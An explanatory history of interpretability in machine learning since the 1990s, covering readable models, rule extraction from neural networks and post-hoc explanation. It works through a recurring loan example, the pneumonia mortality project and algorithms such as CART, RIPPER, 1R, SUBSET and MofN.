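# Readable models, rule extraction and post-hoc explanation: a history of interpretability in AI since the 1990s

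## What are the three ways of making a learned model understandable?

A machine-learned model is a procedure that a computer builds from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows steps written by a programmer. For example, a learning algorithm given several thousand old loan files, including whether each borrower repaid, produces a model that predicts whether a new applicant will repay. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models. Interpretability research tries to make them understandable to the people who build them, rely on them or are affected by them. Since about 2016, much of this research has been called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

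People want understandable models for different reasons. Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions a borrower who is refused a loan and might use the reasons to strengthen the next application, or contest a false premise in them. Developers want to catch models that are right for the wrong reason. If the only orange things in a set of training pictures are basketballs, a model may label every orange thing a basketball, and its score on similar pictures will not reveal the fault.

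Many models that predict well are black boxes, whose workings a person cannot follow, either because they are too complex or because the owner hides them. Since the 1990s researchers have responded in three ways. They have trained models simple enough to read, built readable imitations of unreadable models, and kept unreadable models in use while supplying explanations alongside them.

### One loan application, treated three ways

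An invented bank holds five facts about each applicant: yearly income, total debts, months in the current job, late payments in the past two years, and age. It refuses Anna, who is 24, earns 30,000 a year, owes 15,000, has been in her job for eight months and has one late payment.

Suppose first that the bank decides by a short list of rules, which a learning algorithm has picked out from the old files:

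1. If there are three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 40 per cent of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than a year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, grant the loan.

Anna falls under the second rule. A clerk could read her the same rule that produced the decision, so no further explanation is needed. This is called intrinsic interpretability, which means the model's own form is simple enough for a person to read.

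A rule list can still be too long to understand. The strictest test of transparency that Lipton considers, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person can take the inputs and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. A list of four hundred rules would fail. A decision tree (a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision) is harder to classify, because a tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen questions for any one applicant. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a big one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Parts that are easy to read can also mislead. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In one that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending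 on whether the model also has data on old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network. A small one might have twenty units in its middle layer. Each unit multiplies the five inputs by five weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a curved function to the sum. A last unit does the same with the twenty results and gives a number between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.5. The weights and constants add up to 141 adjustable numbers. Training starts them at random values, then repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error on the old files.

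Anyone with a calculator could work through Anna's case in 120 multiplications and arrive at 0.31 without understanding why. Debt enters the calculation through twenty different weights, some positive and some negative, and because of the curves, the effect of each depends on the other four inputs. No single number represents the judgment that she owes too much. Corbett-Clark (1998) made the general point in *Explanation from Neural Networks* that the weights define the boundaries between classes only implicitly and are hard to analyse. A printout of the rules a program applied may or may not help its reader, as Preece (2018) remarks in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, but a set of network weights is unlikely to inform anyone.

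The bank may still prefer the network if it predicts better than the rules. It can then try model extraction, which means building a readable model that imitates a trained black box over its whole range of inputs. The bank runs the network on a large number of applications, records each answer as "grant" or "refuse", and trains a decision tree on those answers. The tree therefore learns to predict the network's decisions rather than whether applicants repaid. Such an imitation is called a surrogate model, and the process is called rule extraction when it produces a set of rules or a tree. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an algorithm for doing this, named TREPAN.

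In the extracted tree, Anna's path might lead to refusal because her debts are above 45 per cent of her income and she has been in her job for less than ten months. If the bank retires the network and decides by the tree, that path is the reason for her refusal, just as the rule was. If the bank keeps using the network, her refusal came from the network, and the path is a reason for it only so far as the tree resembles the network.

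Post-hoc explanation keeps the trained model in use, even though people can't read it, and explains how it behaves. Anna gets a note: "Debts at half of income counted most against this application, followed by the short time in the job. With debts below 11,000 the result would have been a loan." The first sentence is a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. The second is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Both are local explanations because they concern a single prediction. A global explanation would describe how the network treats debt in general. The bank keeps all of the network's predictive performance, but neither Anna nor the clerk can check the note by reading the model.

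### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

An imitation can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. The table shows ten past borrowers whose loans have ended. The bank has run their old applications through the network and through two different trees meant to imitate it.

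| Borrower | What happened | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | repaid | grant | grant | grant |
| 4 | repaid | grant | grant | refuse |
| 5 | repaid | grant | refuse | grant |
| 6 | repaid | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 7 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 8, 9 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | defaulted | grant | grant | refuse |

The network is right about eight of the ten borrowers and wrong about borrowers 6 and 10. Tree A disagrees with the network only on borrower 5, so its fidelity is nine in ten. It repeats both of the network's mistakes and adds one more, so its accuracy is seven in ten. Tree B is also right about eight borrowers, but not the same eight, and it agrees with the network on only six of the ten. Tree B is the better choice for a bank that wants to replace its network, while Tree A better shows what the network does, including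 its mistakes. Researchers usually report both fidelity and accuracy, which *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes as the typical metrics for models that mimic a black box.

An explanation with perfect fidelity can still give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose that every applicant under 25 in the bank's files has also been in the job for less than a year. The network might rely on age while the tree asks about months of employment, and the two would agree on every file the bank owns. Anna would hear that her job was too new when the decision had depended on her age, and the difference would matter to her and perhaps to a court. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, rather than merely sounding plausible or matching the model's outputs. Faithfulness is much harder to measure than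 the other two, since nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare with. The same problem may apply to people, since, as Lipton observes, the processes by which they make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them.

### What researchers inherited around 1990

Work on explanation in artificial intelligence predates the problem of understanding neural networks. In the 1970s the main examples were expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists. The most often cited is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. Under its Rule 009, for instance, an organism that is round and stains gram-negative is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8.

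*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, is a revised version of a 1977 paper. It reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program states its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and displays the rule it is trying to apply, separating the conditions it has already established from the one still open. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up a level and shows the goal of identifying the organism, along with the rule that connects the category to the identity. HOW moves down a level, to the basis for a conclusion. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

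The program could do this because it kept a tree of every goal it had pursued, with the rules it had tried and the reason each failed. It could also translate any rule into English, since all the rules drew on a library of 60 basic elements with a template for each. The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and at the weekly meetings the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. When they surveyed 200 physicians almost ten years later, high-quality explanation came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, so it is no evidence that explanations improved prescribing.

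MYCIN's answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the text came from the rules that ran, but they were not always easy to understand. Preece notes that long chains of rules are hard to follow, and that the explanations left out parts of the program written as ordinary code, such as the part that listed drugs. When the project's members reviewed the program's poor answers, they found a deeper fault. The program could display a rule but contained no information about why the conclusion follows from the conditions. This may not matter to a specialist who already knows the rule, but a student learns very little from it.

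Later expert-system researchers tried to repair this, and in 1993 Swartout and Moore set out five desiderata for explanations. An explanation should reasonably represent what the system does (fidelity), be understandable, and give enough detail to justify the decision (sufficiency). Providing explanations should also not take up most of the effort of building the system, or slow it down much. Fidelity and understandability are in tension, as MYCIN had shown. "Fidelity" here means what is now called faithfulness, not the percentage in the table above. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) had already required explanations to reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning accurately. It therefore ruled out text written in advance by a programmer, because the program would change and nobody could guarantee that the text still matched.

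Specialists had to write an expert system's rules by hand. Donald Michie set the standard for programs that learn when he proposed three criteria in 1988. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules or logical formulas. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach the result to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied the same data without help. Anna's bank could test for this by giving one group of clerks the rule list and another the old files, then comparing how well each group predicts repayment. The bank's neural network would meet only the weak criterion.

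In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues suggested that the field dropped most of this because predictive accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. Definitions of machine learning in the 1990s therefore kept only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. They knew of no earlier attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion to a working system. They defined comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying a program that is then taken away. In their trial, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples, but applied it correctly once they were given a learning system's definition. The trial covered only one kind of concept and one kind of program, but it shows that researchers could have measured comprehensibility earlier.

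### Labels that came later

Hardly anyone in the 1990s sorted the work into the three groups described here. The usual term was "comprehensibility". Thrun opens his 1994 conference paper, *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, by complaining that networks exhibit "a low degree of human comprehensibility", and Craven titled his 1996 thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. According to Preece, machine-learning researchers increasingly favored "interpretable" over "explainable" from the late 1990s.

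Most people now learn Lipton's distinction between transparency (how does the model work?) and post-hoc explanation (what else can the model tell me?). Extraction fits neither category well, because an extracted tree is a transparent model built afterwards to explain an opaque one. Many taxonomies, including that of Confalonieri and colleagues, class extraction as a post-hoc method. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, go further and describe explaining a black box as a search for a more interpretable surrogate. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divides the history into intrinsically interpretable models and post-hoc interpretation, with no separate category for extraction.

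Who gets credit for post-hoc explanation depends on how broadly the term is used. In the broad sense, it already includes Thrun's rules of 1994 and Craven and Shavlik's tree of 1995, so the idea is clearly that old. If the term means only an account of a model that stays in use, we can't date the idea from these two papers alone and need to look at other work from those years.

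## How did researchers of the 1990s learn models that people could read?

In the 1990s, models that people could read from the start were usually decision trees, sets of rules, or additive models, which sum one curve for each input. Researchers had workable programs for all three by the middle of the decade, but they were less sure how much accuracy a bank or a hospital would lose by using such models.

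### Growing a tree

The statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues published CART (classification and regression trees) in 1984. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan published C4.5, a successor to his program ID3, in 1993. Both programs repeatedly split the training examples into smaller groups, each time using the question that makes the groups least mixed.

Suppose Anna's bank has files on 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. For all 100 files, the impurity is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. This is the chance that two files picked at random (putting the first back before picking the second) have different outcomes, so a group in which everyone repaid has an impurity of zero.

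The program then tries every yes-or-no question it can form from the five facts about each applicant. For a number such as income, it tries every cut-off between neighbouring values. Here are two of the candidates:

| Question | Answer | Repaid | Defaulted | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more late payments? | yes | 2 | 18 | 0.180 |
| | no | 58 | 22 | 0.399 |
| Under 25? | yes | 15 | 15 | 0.500 |
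| | no | 45 | 25 | 0.459 |

The question about late payments lowers the impurity, weighted by group size, to 0.2 × 0.180 + 0.8 × 0.399 = 0.355, while the question about age lowers it only to 0.471. CART would therefore put late payments at the top of the tree and then search again within each of the two groups, without ever changing an earlier choice.

Unless stopped, this process continues until almost every group is pure, and by then the tree fits chance patterns in the old files. Both programs therefore grow a large tree and prune it. CART adds a penalty for every leaf (an end point of the tree) and sets the size of the penalty by testing on files it held back. C4.5 measures impurity by entropy instead of Gini, and when pruning, it estimates that each leaf's error rate will be higher on new cases than it was in training.

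Pruning also makes trees easier to read, which was one of Quinlan's aims. In *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1987), he complained that accurate trees were often too complex for experts to understand, and he doubted that such opaque trees should be called knowledge. C4.5 came with a second program that rewrote each path through the tree as a rule and dropped the conditions that did not help.

### Rules and curves

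Other programs learned rules without growing a tree first. William Cohen's RIPPER, described in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995), starts by learning rules for the rarer outcome, which for the bank is default. It randomly splits the files, using two thirds to grow each rule and one third to prune it.

A new rule begins with no conditions, so it covers every file. RIPPER adds the condition with the highest gain, *p* × (log₂(*p*/(*p*+*n*)) − log₂(*P*/(*P*+*N*))), where *P* and *N* are the numbers of defaulters and repayers the rule covers before the addition, and *p* and *n* are the numbers it covers afterwards. If the growing set holds 27 defaulters and 40 repayers, and "debts exceed 40 per cent of income" is true of 20 defaulters and 10 repayers, the gain is about 14.5. A condition has a high gain if it raises the share of defaulters among the covered files without excluding too many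 defaulters. RIPPER keeps adding conditions until the rule covers no repayers in the growing set.

By then the rule may be too specific. Suppose it reads "debts exceed 40 per cent of income, less than a year in the job, income below 22,000". RIPPER scores it on the pruning set by subtracting the number of repayers it covers from the number of defaulters it covers, then dividing by the total number of people it covers. If the full rule covers three defaulters and one repayer, it scores 0.5. Without the last condition it might cover seven defaulters and one repayer, which scores 0.75, so RIPPER deletes that condition. It then sets aside the files the rule covers and starts on the next rule. It stops, roughly speaking, when another rule would take more space to write down than it saves in listing exceptions. Finally, it tries to replace or revise each rule in the list. RIPPER matched or beat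 the rules from C4.5 on 22 of 37 test problems, and it ran much faster on large and noisy datasets.

Statisticians had a different kind of readable model. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in 1986. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model computes

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(months in job) + …

where β₀ is a constant and each *f* is a curve that the program draws from the data. In the classical method, the program fits one curve at a time to whatever the other curves leave unexplained, and goes round repeatedly until the curves settle. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

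Suppose the constant is −1.0. Anna's debts add 0.8, her eight months in the job 0.5, her late payment 0.1 and her age 0.1, while her income subtracts 0.2. The total is 0.3, which converts to a 57 per cent chance of default. A clerk can see that debt counted most. A given level of debt also adds the same amount for every applicant, whereas in the bank's neural network the effect of debt depended on the other four inputs. But a purely additive model can't represent debt mattering only for people who are new in their jobs.

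### How much accuracy did simple rules lose?

Holte (1993) reported an extreme test in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. His program, 1R, builds a rule from only one feature. For each value of a feature, it predicts the most common outcome among the training examples with that value. It tries every feature this way and keeps the one whose rule makes the fewest mistakes. The bank's rule might be "refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent of income, otherwise grant".

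Holte compared 1R with an early release of C4.5 on 16 datasets, most of them standard test problems from a collection at the University of California at Irvine. The datasets included records of breast cancer and thyroid patients, votes in the US Congress, and descriptions of mushrooms, soybean diseases and chess endgames. He trained both programs on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 25 times.

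On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees, but two datasets accounted for much of that gap. 1R classified 67.6 per cent of the chess endgames correctly, compared with 99.2 per cent for the trees, and on the soybeans the figures were 81.0 and 97.5 per cent. Over the other 14 datasets, the average gap was 3.1 points. Smell alone is enough to correctly classify 98.4 per cent of the mushrooms as edible or poisonous.

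Holte concluded that anyone who proposes a complex model should show that it is correspondingly more accurate than a simple one. He recommended a "simplicity first" method of research, in which a program searches simple rules and moves on to slightly more complex ones only to repair specific failures. He also considered whether researchers had made the datasets easy, and judged that they had probably done so for only two, the chess and soybean sets, on which 1R did worst. He accepted that some real problems, such as predicting a protein's structure, were hard in a way these datasets were not.

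A gap of a few points in his figures can mean different things. On the thyroid data, 1R scored 97.2 per cent and the trees 99.1, but 1R made three times as many mistakes, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored 95.2. On the breast cancer data, the gap was small because neither program had learned much. The trees scored 72.0 per cent and 1R 68.7, while always guessing the most common answer scored 70.3. The trees were not very complex. They needed 2.3 features to classify the average example, although the longest path in a tree averaged 6.6. The comparison is good evidence that complex models had little room to do better on the usual test problems of the period, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of problems.

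Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, pointed out that 1R, like most practical learning programs, often dismisses a feature as irrelevant when it is highly relevant in combination with another. They extended 1R to avoid this.

### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, working with others from Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. Their project has since become one of the best-known examples used to argue for readable models. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, existing illnesses, blood tests and X-ray results, and stated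 whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11 per cent did. The team trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a project whose doctors wanted a model simple enough to work through on paper. They also wanted about 99 per cent of the patients it called low-risk to survive, and the team adapted a rule learner to this survival requirement. One of its rules labelled patients low-risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Another labelled patients high-risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60.

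Ordinary training treats all mistakes alike, so the team penalised the program more for a low-risk label on a patient who died than for a high-risk label on a patient who lived. When the first penalty was 30 times the second, the rules labelled 35 per cent of the test patients low-risk, and 1 per cent of those died. This model classified only 45 per cent of all the patients correctly, compared with 90 per cent when the penalties were equal, but it was more useful because it met the doctors' standard.

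The 1997 comparison covered eight methods, including the rules, logistic regression and a neural network. Each model picked a fraction of the patients as likely survivors, and the team counted how many of those patients had died. At every fraction from 10 to 60 per cent, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that to show another model differed reliably from logistic regression, a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and for some comparisons more than two million.

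The models differed far more in size. The network had about 600 weights, and the team listed as weaknesses that people could not easily inspect what it had learned or add medical knowledge to it. The smallest model used nine findings and ten numbers. The rule sets had 90 to 427 rules, 204 on average, and when rules disagreed about a patient, the program took a weighted vote. A doctor could read any one rule but would have struggled to follow a whole set.

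Later accounts report a larger advantage for the network. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues tested 11 models on a second, smaller group of patients, some of whom had been treated at home. The best was a network that learned to predict several related outcomes at once, unlike the plain network of 1997. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues compared networks of this kind with logistic regression by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one of the project's datasets, but the network's lead was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 hospital patients.

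The project nevertheless decided against trying the network on patients, because the rule learner had learned a rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. This rule appears in neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 one. The well-known version of the story comes from Rich Caruana, who had been on the team.

The rule described the records correctly. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had reduced these patients' deaths.

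The team had already stated the assumption that failed here in both papers from the 1990s. The records covered only people in hospital, so any model trained on them could be useful only if patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would have contained the same pattern. Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the fault either, because doctors had treated those patients in the same way.

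According to Caruana and colleagues, the team assumed that the network had learned that asthma lowers risk. The team could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but it had no way to find out what else the network had learned. Pregnant women might also have looked safe because they received more intensive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

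In 2015 Caruana and colleagues used the same patients, split into the same training and test sets, to fit an additive model. It had one curve for each of the 46 findings, plus ten terms for pairs of findings, which could be shown as coloured grids. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so it recovered most or all of the network's advantage. The model also learned the asthma pattern again. A doctor could remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk, but the new value would have to come from medical judgment because the records did not contain it.

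The curves also showed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that the database recorded every normal heart rate as zero. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain, so the team had no warning of that problem. The rules captured only some of the patterns in the data, and the team was fortunate that the asthma pattern was among them.

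Whether a model needs correcting also depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, who wants to know which patients will die under the care they normally get, but becomes dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide what care to give.

### Breiman's marks for trees and forests

Breiman, who had helped invent CART, argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he criticised most statisticians for assuming that a simple formula had produced their data and drawing conclusions from the formula without checking how well it predicted. He belonged to a minority who treated the process behind the data as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on new cases.

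Leo Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, his own recent invention, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A forest combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples and allowed to consider only a few randomly chosen features at each split. In his tests, replacing a single tree with a forest reduced the error in recognising printed letters from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent, but the error on a set of diabetes records fell only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent.

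Breiman advised people to get the most accurate model first and then try to find out how it works. For example, he gave a global post-hoc explanation of a random forest by scrambling a feature's values and counting the extra mistakes, which showed how much the forest relied on that feature.

Breiman's A+ for readability is hard to defend for trees in general. Quinlan had complained 14 years earlier about accurate trees that experts couldn't understand. A tree that distinguishes 26 letters needs at least 26 leaves and in practice has far more, so the tree that earned the B for prediction may be too large to deserve an A+ for readability. Breiman also pointed out that removing two or three per cent of the examples can produce a quite different tree with nearly the same error rate. A clerk could still use either tree to explain why a loan was refused, but should hesitate to treat the factors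 it tests as the real causes of default.

His claim about accuracy holds only for some problems. Holte reproduces an experiment by Buntine and Niblett that compared four ways of choosing splits for single trees on 12 datasets, and the less accurate trees were nearly always the larger ones. On the mushroom dataset, the two best methods gave trees with about 12 leaves and an error of 1.4 per cent, while the worst gave trees with about 49 leaves and an error of 8.8 per cent.

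The pneumonia data provide a more direct test, because Caruana and colleagues also trained a random forest on them. Breiman had given random forests an F for interpretability. The forest scored an AUC of 0.846, and a plain additive model, a sum of curves with no pairwise terms, scored 0.854. Doctors had selected the 46 findings because each was likely to matter, which probably made the task easier for simple models than recognising letters from measurements of their shapes. Cynthia Rudin later rejected the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

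Breiman's marks also don't measure whether experts will use a model once they have read it. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle studied this in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). They used a program to learn rules from two medical datasets, one on dementia screening, and showed the rules to experts. In some runs they fixed in advance whether each finding could count for or against a conclusion, which would exclude, for instance, a rule that treats not knowing the date as a sign of good mental health. The rules learned under these constraints were at least as accurate as the others, and the experts were on average more willing to use them. The experts could read both kinds, so their preference had more to do with whether the rules agreed with what they already knew than with readability.

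That preference is reasonable, but it would have made a serious problem harder to notice in the pneumonia project. If the team had allowed asthma only to raise the predicted risk, the rule learner would have produced a more acceptable model, without the strange rule. The doctors would have had much less reason to suspect that the records reflected treatment as well as illness, or that the network had learned something dangerous from them.

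## How were rules read out of a network's weights?

The owner of a trained network can inspect all its weights, and many early extraction methods used them to work out which combinations of inputs switch a unit on. In 1988, two groups that were building expert systems published methods for getting rules from networks.

To avoid writing an expert system's rules by hand, Stephen Gallant trained a neural network on examples and used it as the knowledge base. His program, MACIE, stored the network as a table of whole numbers. It drew conclusions from the facts a user entered, prompted the user for important missing facts, and displayed if-then rules to justify its conclusions. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, regards the routine that produced these rules as the origin of the field. MYCIN had displayed the rules it was applying, but MACIE's table contained no rules, so a user could no longer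 assume that a displayed rule matched the program's calculation.

Saito and Nakano built a network for medical diagnosis. Its hidden units (the units between the inputs and the outputs) had no names, so they observed how the outputs responded to the inputs and looked for rules that linked the two directly. There were too many combinations to try, so they allowed at most four conditions in a rule. Duch notes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that they also ignored conditions that never occurred in the training examples. Towell and Shavlik (1993) report in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that they still got more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs.

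### Subset search

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented KT, an algorithm that searches one unit at a time. He successfully applied it to a network that detected wind shear from infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of this kind of search, called SUBSET.

The search depends on a simplification. If a unit's curve is steep, its output is close to 1 when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold, and close to 0 otherwise. SUBSET treats every unit as fully on or fully off, so each connection carries either its whole weight or nothing. The unit is then on exactly when

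*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … > *θ*

where each *w* is a weight, each *x* is 0 or 1, and *θ* is the threshold.

Suppose a unit in a network at Anna's bank pushes towards refusal. It has a threshold of 4.5 and four yes-or-no inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | debts exceed 40 per cent of income | 3 |
| B | less than a year in the job | 3 |
| C | at least one late payment | 3 |
| D | income above 50,000 | −1 |

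The program searches for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the unit is on, whatever the other inputs are. It starts with single inputs, but A gives only 3, which is not enough, and the same is true of B and C. It then tries pairs. A and B give 6. D can reduce this to 5, which is still above the threshold, and C can only add to the total, so the program writes the rule "if A and B, then on". It finds "if A and C, then on" and "if B and C, then on" in the same way. It deletes the rule for A, B and C together because the shorter rules already cover it.

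D does not appear in any of the three rules because it can never change the result. If its weight were −2, A and B would no longer be enough, because D could lower their total to 6 − 2 = 4. The program would then return four rules: A and B but not D; A and C but not D; B and C but not D; and A, B and C together.

Fu's algorithm also finds disconfirming rules, which give conditions under which a unit is off. In the original example, an applicant with neither A nor B can total at most 3, so one such rule is "if not A and not B, then off".

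For a whole network, the program repeats this for every hidden and output unit, and the reader has to follow the rules from one unit to the next. The rules for the bank's unit are easy to follow because there are only three of them. Now take a unit with ten inputs of equal weight that is on when at least five are true. There are 252 ways to choose five inputs out of ten, and each needs its own rule. A cleverer search would not shorten the list. If exactly five inputs are true, some rule has to cover that case, and the rule must name all five, because otherwise it would also apply when only four are true. The numbers grow quickly for units that need half of their inputs:

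| Inputs | Sets of inputs that could form a rule | Ordinary rules needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 155,117,520 |

Every practical version of the search therefore stops early. Saito and Nakano limited the number of conditions in a rule, but this kind of limit fails when the problem needs long rules. For one of Towell and Shavlik's DNA problems, the lowest limit they considered safe could still have required the program to examine more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules per unit instead, which gave them about 300 rules for each problem and a noticeably worse copy of the network.

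### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists from SUBSET were often repetitive. Together, the bank's three rules mean that the unit is on if at least 2 of A, B and C are true. This is called an M-of-N rule, and one such rule replaces all 252 rules for the ten-input unit. Ordinary rules are special cases, since "all of these" is N-of-N and "any of these" is 1-of-N.

Their algorithm, MofN, assumes that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable. Training rarely makes weights exactly equal, so suppose that A, B and C have weights of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The algorithm has six steps:

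1. It merges the closest weights into groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. A, B and C form one group, and D is alone in another.
2. It gives every member of a group the group's average weight, so A, B and C all get 3.
3. It removes groups that make no difference. A, B and C can contribute 0, 3, 6 or 9, and taking away 1 never moves a total across 4.5, so D goes.
4. It fixes the weights and retrains the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit comes on. It also makes the curves steeper, so that units behave more like switches.
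5. It writes each unit as a rule. Here the unit is on if 3 × (the number true among A, B and C) is more than 4.5.
6. It simplifies the arithmetic where possible, which leaves "at least 2 of A, B, C".

The third step also includes a less strict test. The program runs the training examples through the network, sets each group's contribution to zero in turn, and removes the group if this never changes whether the unit is on. The test saves a lot of work, but a group that made no difference for any past borrower might still affect the result for a new applicant.

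The last step is harder when several groups remain. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on if 5.1 × (the number true among B, C, D and E) plus 3.5 × (the number true among X, Y and Z) is more than 10. This becomes three rules: at least two from the first group, or one from the first and two from the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the program keeps the weighted sum. The computation needed for the whole method grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections to a unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

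### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik translated rules written by specialists into a network, with a unit for each condition or conclusion and strong connections wherever a rule linked them. They added weak connections elsewhere so that training could find what the specialists had missed. After training, they extracted a corrected set of rules, which kept the specialists' names for the hidden units.

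They tested this on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA to which a protein binds to start the expression of a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and a set of rules from the biological literature that recognised none of the promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. For this they used 1,000 sequences.

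On the promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than the rules from C4.5, SUBSET and two programs that used the specialists' rules without a network. On the splice junctions, C4.5 did as well as the networks, so someone who only wanted readable rules could have used it without training a network.

The MofN rules gave the same answer as the network on 93 per cent of the splice-junction examples, compared with 87 per cent for the SUBSET rules. On the promoter examples, the figures were 99 and 87 per cent. Towell and Shavlik measured this fidelity on the training examples, which makes it weaker evidence than agreement on new sequences would be. On the splice junctions, the MofN rules agreed with 95 per cent of the network's correct answers but only 31 per cent of its mistakes.

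The MofN rules were slightly more accurate than the networks on new splice-junction sequences. Towell and Shavlik thought this was because extraction removes weak connections that have picked up chance patterns in the training examples. In earlier tests the rules had also beaten the networks on promoters, but that advantage disappeared once Towell and Shavlik trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting.

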